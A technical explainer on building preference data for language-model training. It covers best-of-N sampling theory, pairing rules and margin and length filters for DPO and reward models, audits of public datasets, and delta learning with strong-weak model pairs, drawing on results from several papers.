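A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the sampling program draws one at random. The temperature, $T$, controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If one token has a probability of 80% and another 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 to 67% and 33%.

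At temperatures near zero, the model writes almost the same response every time, which leaves little to compare. At very high temperatures, strange word choices spoil most responses. The two main sampling experiments below used 0.7 and 0.8. If many prompts produce near-duplicate responses or tied scores, the temperature is probably too low.

### What the best of N gains

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The table assumes that the quality of the policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution. It shows how many standard deviations above average the kept response lies, first with a perfect judge and then with one whose scores correlate 0.6 with true quality. The last two columns give upper limits on how often the judge scores the kept response above a single ordinary response, and on how far best-of-N sampling moves from the original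 policy.

| N | Gain, perfect judge | Gain, judge with correlation 0.6 | Win rate, at most | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.1 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.4 | 98% | 3.17 |

The policy writes N responses and the judge scores them, so compute grows in proportion to N. Going from 4 responses to 64 takes 16 times as much compute and gives 2.3 times the gain.

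With an imperfect judge, the gain from choosing the top-scoring response is proportional to the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. If both are normally distributed and correlate 0.6, a response that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, only 0.6 standard deviations better than average. The same ratio applies to the top-scoring response, so the pipeline gets 60% of the gain a perfect judge would give, however many responses it samples. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 would gain as much from 16 responses as this one does from 64, so spending on a better judge can help more than spending on more samples. The calculation assumes that the link between score and quality holds for extreme scores too, which may be false because the top response in a large sample may score highly due to a weakness in the judge.

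The best of N responses has a win rate of at most N/(N+1) against one more response from the same policy. Each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so the extra one wins once in N + 1 times.

The limit in the last column is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. To derive it, rank all possible responses by score and let $u$ be the fraction that a given response beats. For a single random response, $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of N, it has density $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density under best-of-N sampling:

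$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log (N u^{N-1})\big] = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the distance, though many papers had treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N picks the better one with probability $1 - 1/2^N$, and the distance never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so unlikely that N samples almost never contain a repeat, which is normally true of long answers but not of yes-or-no answers.

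The choice of judge also determines which responses end up in the data. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a paper on describing a language model's internal representations in words, compared scoring rules on 30,000 inputs with eight candidate texts each. Where both rules could form a pair, two that differed only slightly in their weights gave the same chosen and rejected texts 97.8% of the time, while two that measured different things did so only 14.2% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 2%, since eight candidates allow 56 ordered pairs. The same sampled responses can therefore produce mostly different preference pairs depending on the scoring rule, though these figures don't show which rule was better.

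### From 64 samples to 200

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used large samples to improve reward models. They trained a base preference model on half of a set of human-labelled pairs, then sampled 64 responses from the policy for each prompt in the other half. For each prompt, they paired the responses that the base model ranked best and worst. They then trained a new reward model on equal parts of human and synthetic pairs.

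Their base model compares two responses at a time, and comparing all 64 with each other would take 2,016 comparisons. They ran a knockout tournament instead, which took 94. They first paired the responses at random, then ran knockout rounds among the 32 winners to find the best response and among the 32 losers to find the worst.

The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts, with an 11-billion-parameter model. The middle column shows how often the reward model matched human labels that were not in its training data. For the last column, each reward model picked the best of 64 new summaries, and a separately trained preference model compared that summary with an ordinary one.

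| Synthetic pairs added to the human ones | Agreement with human labels | Win rate of its pick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two samples, labelled by the base model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best of 64 with a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best of 64 with worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With two samples, the base model labelled every pair, including close calls, and its mistakes made the new model slightly worse. Keeping only the extremes of a larger sample made the pairs easier to label correctly. Across the datasets, agreement rose by up to about 2.3 points, while doubling the human data typically adds about one. Pace and colleagues think the synthetic pairs did better partly because they came from the policy itself, whereas the human-labelled responses often came from other models. The gains were smaller where the base model was less accurate. They had expected very large samples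 to include responses that the base model scored too highly, but saw no sign of this with 64 samples.

Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, sampled up to 200 responses per prompt. The Meta team wanted to match the company's own Llama 3 8B Instruct with only 9,000 human-labelled examples, 5,000 for SFT and 4,000 to train the judge. Each round used 50,000 new prompts and ten million responses. Ten rounds of synthesis and training took about five days on 512 H100 processors. On five benchmarks scored by GPT-4o, the final model averaged 8.22 out of 10, against 8.25 for Llama 3 Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, the two were almost level, at 22.8% and 22.9%.

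Ranking this many responses requires fine-grained scores, because on a scale of whole numbers up to 10, many of the 200 would share the top score. Yasunaga and colleagues therefore averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, which produces values like 9.21. The best response's score from an outside reward model kept rising as the number of samples increased to 200.

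They also tested how to divide a fixed number of samples among prompts. The trained model scored 7.89 with 200 samples for each of 50,000 prompts, 7.88 with 400 for each of 25,000, and 7.80 with 100 for each of 100,000. These differences are small, so 200 samples per prompt is a reasonable setting for that budget but not necessarily the best one.

To keep the responses varied, a third of them came from the latest model and the rest from two early SFT versions, trained with different random seeds, which wrote weaker but more diverse responses. Yasunaga and colleagues report that using only the latest model led to more made-up facts because each round reinforced errors from the one before. The measured benefit of mixing was tiny, with a score of 7.55 on MT-Bench compared with 7.53 for the latest model alone, using the same total number of samples.

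### When a larger sample hurts

ALMA's main experiments trained only on the best response, so sampling more responses could only improve the training target. When the best and worst responses are kept as a pair, sampling more also makes the rejected response worse.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama 3 models and two Mistral models with DPO, using prompts from UltraFeedback and a reward model to judge the responses. When they raised the number of responses sampled per prompt from 5 to 200 and kept pairing the best response with the worst, results on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or fell. The decline was clearest for Llama 3 Instruct.

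To find out why, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, for 84 runs. In most cases, the best pairing took the chosen response from two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one from two below. For Llama 3 Instruct, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Pairs with small score gaps did much worse. With the same chosen response and a rejected one from one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%. No pairing made a model worse than it was before DPO.

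A lower training loss does not necessarily mean a better model. Xiao and colleagues tracked the loss for six pairings and found that best-and-worst pairs gave the lowest loss but not the best model. They suspect overfitting. The policy can easily distinguish an excellent answer from a terrible one, and once it does, DPO's weighting gives that pair little further influence.

Rare failures make the problem worse. Suppose one response in a hundred is broken, for example because it repeats itself endlessly or switches language halfway. The worst of 200 responses will be broken 87% of the time, but the worst of five only 5% of the time. A dataset built from the best and worst of large samples may therefore teach the policy mainly to avoid failures it seldom produces.

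Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to use the best of all N responses as the chosen one and the worst of five drawn at random as the rejected one. Results improved as N grew, up to a point, and were similar with a second reward model. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it lies on average only 1.16 standard deviations below. The rejected response's exact position may matter less than avoiding both the bottom of the distribution and the responses close to the top.

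### Best with worst, random or moderately low

The evidence on pairing rules depends on what the pairs will train. For reward models, West-of-N found that pairing the best response with the worst worked clearly better than pairing it with a random one. A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, including bad responses, so it probably benefits from seeing some in training. Wrong labels are also a serious problem for reward models, and they are least common in pairs with the widest gap in quality.

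For DPO, the case for using the worst response is weaker. Yasunaga and colleagues tried ALMA with DPO and got the best results by pairing the best of 200 responses with a random one. *RS-DPO* (Khaki and colleagues, 2024) found little difference between the two rules, according to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025). With four or five samples, the worst response is usually only below average, so pairing the best with the worst is a sensible default. With dozens or hundreds, it is safer to pair the best with a random or moderately low response.

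Some newer methods don't fix the positions at all. *Ada-RS* (2026), which trains models to reason at length only when it helps, considers many pairs per prompt and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score margin:

$$p = e^{(\Delta - \Delta_{\max})/\beta_{\mathrm{rs}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the pair's margin, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest margin available, and $\beta_{\mathrm{rs}}$ sets how strict the rule is. If $\beta_{\mathrm{rs}} = 1$ and the largest margin is 4, the method always accepts a pair with a margin of 4, but accepts a pair with a margin of 3 about 37% of the time and one with a margin of 1 about 5% of the time. The method therefore favors pairs with wide margins while keeping some variety in the data.

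*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead considers how uncertain the scores are. Its reward estimate for each response has a lower and an upper bound. One of its rules, InfoMax, picks the two responses whose comparison is the most uncertain, regardless of how good they are, because the reward model should learn most from that comparison. Another, double Thompson sampling, draws a random value between each response's bounds and picks the response with the highest value, then redraws until a different response has the highest. This favours good responses but sometimes picks one whose reward estimate may be too low.

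### Which side of the pair matters more

Pan and colleagues tested the choice of chosen and rejected responses separately. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then ran DPO on an SFT-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In one series they always chose the best response and varied the rejected one, and in the other they always rejected the worst and varied the chosen one. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs, for two sets of prompts. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

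| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst added 2.9. The chosen response mattered more in these data, though pairing the best response with the worst scored highest in both sets.

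Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and the rejected one, so the series that varied the chosen response can't separate the two effects on its own. Pan and colleagues therefore built more datasets from UltraFeedback. When the gap stayed about the same, improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the chosen responses were identical and only the gap widened, the gain was 0.8 to 1.4 points.

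They also worked out which policy DPO would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be how often response $y$ appears as the chosen response to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ how often it appears as the rejected one. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

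The formula holds because DPO fits the odds that one response beats another in the data. For two responses $a$ and $b$, pairs with $a$ chosen over $b$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ chosen over $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The odds in favour of $a$ are therefore $\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)$ divided by $\pi_w(b)/\pi_l(b)$. Under DPO's model, the odds are $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(a)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$ divided by $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(b)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)$, all raised to the power $\beta$. Setting the two equal and raising both sides to the power $1/\beta$ gives the formula. The derivation doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true of the people or models that made the judgements.

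Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one, A, and a poor one, B. The reference model writes A 20% of the time. The judge is noisy, so A makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio is squared:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen distribution | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Rejected distribution | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ratio | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Ratio squared | 2.25 | 0.44 |
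| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ratio squared times reference | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Trained policy, after rescaling | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The policy would now write A 56% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ the figure would be 36%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it would be 99.9%, even though the judge favoured A only slightly. Pan and colleagues say that values of $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1 are common. Real training normally stops long before this limit, and most prompts have only one pair, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than the result.

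Adding a third response to the example shows why terrible rejected responses teach little. The new response, C, is gibberish that the reference model almost never writes. C makes up half of the rejected responses, and A and B share the other half in the same proportions as before, so A has 20% and B has 30%. The ratio is now 3 for A and 1.33 for B. A's ratio is still 2.25 times B's, so the trained policy splits its responses between A and B exactly as before. The pairs that reject C, which are half of the total, only teach the policy to avoid a response that the reference model almost never wrote.

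Pan and colleagues make a similar argument for why the rejected side often matters less, which assumes that the rejected distributions differ mainly in responses that rarely appear on the chosen side. The formula itself treats the two sides alike, since halving $\pi_l$ for a response has the same effect as doubling $\pi_w$. It also applies when the best response is paired with a random one. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the reference and rejected terms cancel and the trained policy matches the chosen distribution, so DPO would train the policy to produce the responses that best-of-N sampling picks.

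In one experiment by Pan and colleagues, SFT on only the best UltraFeedback responses scored 35.8, close to the 36.5 from DPO on the best and worst responses. Many of the best responses came from other models, including GPT-4, so much of the gain seems to come from imitating good responses. Adding the policy's own responses to 10% of the data raised one DPO result from 34.5 to 39.4, but helped much less when the chosen responses were poor.

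This may explain the apparent conflict with Xiao and colleagues, who moved the win rate by more than 13 points by changing only the rejected response. In their experiments, the policy wrote all the responses. A policy has less to learn from imitating a response it can already write, so more of the training signal probably comes from the contrast with the rejected response. Delta learning, which pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker one's without a judge, also relies on contrast. AIR favours moderate margins together with high absolute scores, which fits both sets of results.

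### Filtering for margin and length

After the pipeline has formed its pairs, final checks can remove those likely to do harm. The most common check is a minimum score margin, because the judge often misranks responses with close scores. If scores are normally distributed and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, a pair whose scores differ by half a standard deviation has the right label about 60% of the time. This rises to 86% at a difference of two standard deviations and 98% at four.

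Filtering can discard most of the pairs. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares every pair of responses to a legal question on an ordered list of criteria, starting with whether the model should have answered, and the first criterion on which they differ decides the winner. It discards ties, which left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons. Pace and colleagues found that dropping their least confident pairs improved the reward model further. They note that earlier work on human labels had found the opposite, perhaps because the filter left too little data, or because a human judgment between two close responses still carries information that a model's guess doesn't.

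Some recent pipelines also check each response on its own. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), on models that handle images, requires the chosen response to be basically correct, without repetition loops or mixed languages, and the rejected one to have a definite flaw. It keeps the pairs with the widest margins, up to four per prompt, but uses each response at most twice so that the policy doesn't overfit to any one response. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in therapy conversations, pairs a real counsellor's reply with a model's. It also keeps the quality gap from being too wide by dropping trivially poor replies. Three licensed therapists checked 200 pairs and preferred the intended reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

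Length needs its own check, because many judges favour longer answers, and pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses amplifies that bias. If a judge's scores correlate 0.3 with length, the best of four responses will on average be 0.6 standard deviations longer than the worst. With 64 responses, the difference grows to 1.4. A team can check for this by counting how often the chosen response is the longer one. A share far above half suggests that the policy will learn to write at length, unless longer answers are better for those prompts. One remedy is to limit the ratio of the two lengths, as LLM-jp-4 does. Another is to look for a pair of similar length among the remaining samples, so that the prompt need not be discarded.

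### What audits of public datasets found

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five public DPO datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. The largest, TuluDPO, has about 273,000 pairs, and the smallest, HelpSteer, was built from about 10,700 prompts. The others are UltraFeedback, a mixture called ORPO, and a set of programming pairs. They used an independent reward model to score both responses in every pair. In four of the five datasets, the model scored the rejected response higher in 20% to 30% of pairs. This happened less often in the programming pairs, probably because a bug is easier to recognize than a slightly worse explanation.

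Not all of these labels are wrong. Reward models make mistakes too, and the base models in West-of-N agreed with human labels only 67% to 73% of the time. A contradiction is a reason to drop a pair or look at it again, but it doesn't show which label is right. Djuhera and colleagues also found faults that can be identified without another model's scores. Some UltraFeedback pairs had the same GPT-4 score for both responses, so the choice between them was arbitrary. In some programming pairs, the code worked identically and the chosen version only had more comments. TuluDPO also contained many of the same examples as UltraFeedback, so a team that combined the two would train on those twice.

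They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. The first version removed duplicates and kept only pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that the reward model preferred and that had a fairly high score. This left 170,000 pairs. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, a Llama model trained on them scored 54.2, barely above the 54.0 from the much larger TuluDPO, and it got worse at following instructions and writing code. The filters had removed too many examples of some tasks. Adding back 17,000 maths and programming pairs raised the average to 55.4. Another 3,000 pairs for information-seeking and reasoning, with prompts of only average quality, raised it to 56.0. The final version is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave a higher average score for all eight models tested.

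Djuhera and colleagues also report that UltraMix beats RIP, but that comparison is hard to rely on. Their scores for RIP combined with their quality filter are identical to those of the first UltraMix version on all 14 benchmarks. On the Qwen model, their scores for RIP alone are within 0.03 points of TuluDPO's on every benchmark.

Overlap with benchmarks is easier to miss in finished pairs than in new prompts, because public datasets reuse one another's material. Some of UltraFeedback's prompts come from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, best-and-worst pairs from UltraFeedback raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 62.2, while those from Open Assistant 2 raised it only to 48.4. Some of that difference may come from training on the test questions. That can't fully explain high scores, though, since Djuhera and colleagues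 trained a very similar model on UltraFeedback and it scored only 50.3. A team that wants to use the benchmark should search both prompts and responses for its questions before training, and trace each borrowed dataset back to its original sources.

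## Which models should write the responses

The simplest way to get responses is to have the policy write them all, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. Another is to collect responses from a pool of models and have a judge rank them, as in UltraFeedback, which used 17 models. A third, delta learning, uses two fixed models. The stronger model always writes the chosen response and the weaker one always writes the rejected response, so the pipeline needs no judge.

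When the policy writes its own responses, training targets mistakes it actually makes, but the preferred response can't be better than the best one the policy samples. A pool of models offers better and more varied responses but costs more. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, used models with up to 72 billion parameters to answer 271,000 prompts, and having GPT-4o judge the answers cost about $10,000. Delta learning, which treats a stronger model's response as better than a weaker model's, avoids most of that cost and can work even when both models are weaker than the policy.

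### Learning from two weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, removed from UltraFeedback every response written by a model roughly as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They trained two Llama 3 chat models on the rest, so even the chosen responses came from models weaker than the ones being trained. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before this training. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average to 56.1, whereas training it with DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.5.

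To see what the policy learns from such pairs, they ran an experiment on an easily counted trait, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B writes an average of 5.9 per response.

| Training data | Headings per response after training |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
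| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

DPO trained the model to use more headings, and it ended up making almost every word a heading, even though no response in the preference pairs had more than three. This kind of extrapolation can make a policy better than its data, but it can also go too far, because a preference pair only indicates which direction is better.

The result also limits the scope of a theorem by Pan and colleagues, under which DPO can't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. The theorem can hold only if training adjusts each response's probability separately. A real network uses the same weights for every response, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses it has never seen.

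Geng and colleagues also tried using the policy's own responses as the chosen ones. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 50,000 prompts, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected responses. DPO raised the average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the chosen and rejected responses swapped lowered it to 63.2. The gain from DPO is small, but it didn't require any responses better than the policy's own.

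### Replacing Tülu 3's preference data

In a larger test, Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT model but replaced all the responses. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. Generating this data took about 6% of the computation used to generate the original data.

| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
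|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the model it helped to train. Preference data from the same pair of generators also worked about as well as the original data for another SFT model, OLMo 2 7B. Its average rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the generators' data and to 54.8 with the original data.

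The larger model doesn't always write the better response. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels, which always prefer the larger model's response, in 80.5% of pairs. But training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9, so the disagreements apparently did little harm.

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated samples of the models' responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the paired models' ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the quality of the chosen responses also helped, but only until they were about as good as the policy's own.

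Two datasets made the policy worse than no preference training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are far better than the policy's own, pushing down the rejected one suppresses good behaviour.

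### Why two poor teachers can help

They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of that angle for the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. Training pushes the student toward the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one, which improves the student if

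$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0 \,\langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle \;>\; 0$$

The vector $e_0$ is the student's error, the part of its direction perpendicular to the correct one. The vector $e_\Delta$ is the difference between the two teachers' errors, and the angle brackets measure how closely $e_0$ and $e_\Delta$ line up. The first term is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are bad. The second is usually small, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

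If the cosines are 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers and 0.7 for the student, their accuracies are 67%, 60% and 75%, so both teachers are worse than the student. The first term is 0.2 × 0.51, or about 0.10. If the models' errors are unrelated and the space has 10,000 dimensions, the second term is typically about 0.006 in size, too small to cancel the first, so the student improves. Training has to stop in time, though, because long training also teaches the student the teachers' errors.

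Language models often make related errors, and the second term shows when this is dangerous. Training reinforces a mistake the student already makes if the stronger teacher makes it more often than the weaker one.

### Reasoning tasks

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested delta learning on mathematical reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model to prefer solutions from s1-7B to those from the smaller s1-3B, without checking whether any answers were correct. This helped about as much as training the model to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the s1-7B solutions made the model worse.

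They then kept s1-3B as the writer of the rejected responses and tried stronger models, up to 49 billion parameters, for the chosen ones. Scores on maths, the subject of the training prompts, barely changed, but scores on other sciences and on code rose. A wide gap in strength between the two models may therefore matter most for skills that the prompts don't cover.

The correctness of the final answer explained little of the gain. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues paired one model's solutions in every combination of right and wrong answers. Training raised the policy's maths average from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Preferring right solutions to wrong ones worked best, but even the reverse helped. They attribute this to the policy learning from the quality of the reasoning. But the differences are small, and the gain from preferring wrong answers could also mean that some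 of the improvement doesn't depend on the labels.

A judge's ratings of the reasoning were more useful for choosing pairs. Training on the 5,000 pairs whose responses differed most in how well each step followed from the last worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

### Olmo 3's preference data

The open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) combine delta learning with a judged pool. The preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the non-reasoning version, has about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks these down into 125,000 strong-weak pairs, 125,000 judged pairs and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

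In the strong-weak pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, both without a reasoning trace. For the judged pairs, GPT-4.1 rated responses from a pool of 23 open models. Each multi-turn pair is one conversation with two different last replies, one written by a strong model and the other by a weak model. The team made half of these conversations by having a model invent follow-up requests, and the other half by adding related questions or paraphrases as earlier turns.

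The team first built the judged pairs with the pipeline from the previous generation, OLMo 2, but replaced the GPT-4o judge with GPT-4.1 and added newer models to the pool. The trained model did no better overall than with the old data. Its score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.2 to 47.5, but its scores for instruction-following and several kinds of reasoning fell. The team thinks nearly all the generators had become so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed, so they made sure every prompt had some responses from weaker models and used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

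| Preference data | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| New judge and better generators | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring response rejected | 57.4 |
| Strong-weak pairs only | 57.6 |
| Strong-weak and judged pairs | 60.4 |

*Olmo 3* concludes that the two kinds of pair complement each other. That conclusion depends heavily on one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which is a set of hard reasoning tasks. Training on the combined data gave a score of 66.9, against 49.5 for strong-weak pairs and 53.6 for judged pairs. The gain on this benchmark accounts for about 70% of the average gain over strong-weak pairs alone.

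Both kinds of pair favoured long answers. In a fifth of them, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the chat and multi-turn data, the team kept only pairs in which the two responses differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on maths benchmarks, where long answers help, but the team preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. The more concise model was also better after reinforcement learning. The team thinks this is because they capped the smaller model's responses at 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and a concise model makes better use of that space.

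As the number of strong-weak pairs grew, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then fell, while scores on competition maths kept improving for longer. The team therefore tuned dataset size like any other training setting. Adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores, perhaps because the two responses to each prompt differed too little in the skills the benchmarks test.

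### Preference training before reinforcement learning

The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, uses only strong-weak pairs, because too few open models publish their reasoning to make a varied pool. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B scores 83.2 on the same benchmarks. Training the model instead to prefer those responses to Qwen3 0.6B's raised its average to 72.9. The team suspects that the model had nothing more to gain from imitating Qwen3 32B's responses because they were worse than the examples it had already imitated during SFT.

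A separate experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Think model tested whether preference training is still useful if reinforcement learning follows. These are averages on ten benchmarks:

| | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 74.1 |

Models trained with DPO score 2.6 points higher than those without it before reinforcement learning and 2.2 points higher afterward. This is a reason to keep the preference stage even when programs can check many of the answers. Instruction-following is an exception, since DPO lowered the IFEval score from 77.9 to 75.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 82 and 83 with or without DPO. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences could be due to chance.

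### Chosen quality or the gap

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Geng and colleagues found that it hardly matters once it reaches the policy's level, and that most of the gain comes from the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Both teams trained the same Tülu 3 SFT model, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement. Their pairs also produced about the same AlpacaEval 2 score. Training on Pan and colleagues' best-and-worst pairs from UltraFeedback gave 36.5, and training on Geng and colleagues' pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B gave 36.1.

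The chosen/rejected ratio formula from the section on sampling allows for both findings. Suppose every response is either good or bad, and define the odds of a good response as the share of good responses divided by the share of bad ones. The formula then becomes

$$\text{odds}_{\text{student}} = \left(\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{chosen}}}{\text{odds}_{\text{rejected}}}\right)^{1/\beta} \times \text{odds}_{\text{reference}}$$

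Suppose the chosen responses come from a weak model that writes good responses 60% of the time, the rejected ones come from a model that does so 30% of the time, and the policy being trained already does so 70% of the time. Their odds of writing a good response are 1.5, 0.43 and 2.33. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the policy's odds to 1.5 / 0.43 × 2.33, or about 8.2, so it writes good responses 89% of the time. Imitating the chosen responses perfectly would have lowered its rate to 60%.

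The table shows how other generators would change the result for the same policy:

| Chosen responses good | Rejected responses good | Student's responses good |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 89% |
| 60% | 70% (written by the policy) | 60% |
| 90% | 70% (written by the policy) | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 83% |
| 30% | 60% | 40% |

When the policy writes the rejected responses, it only learns to match the chosen ones, so its performance depends on their quality. Pan and colleagues tested this by using the best responses as the fixed chosen ones and having the policy write new rejected responses throughout training. With UltraFeedback prompts, the trained policy scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 35.8 from SFT on the chosen responses.

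When the rejected responses are worse than the policy's own, the policy can learn to write better responses than the chosen ones, as in delta learning. Training on responses from two excellent models of similar quality can improve the policy less than training on responses from two weak models that differ widely in quality, which is consistent with the failed update to Olmo 3's judged data. But the formula predicts that any gap in the right direction helps, so it can't explain why pairing responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32-billion-parameter model made a policy worse.

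The formula assumes unlimited data, perfect optimization and independent draws, and the calculation also assumes that the rates are the same for every prompt. The smaller values of $\beta$ common in practice would make the results more extreme.

The least realistic assumption is that the models differ only in how often their responses are good, since the responses also differ in length, formatting and many other ways. The formula treats all these differences alike, so training amplifies any trait that is more common in the chosen responses, even an unwanted one.

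### When style predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a single stylistic trait gives away when the same two models write every pair. Let $p_c$ be how often the chosen model's responses have the trait, such as bullet points, and $p_r$ how often the rejected model's do. Someone who looked only at that trait could guess which response was the chosen one with accuracy

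$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_c - p_r|}{2}$$

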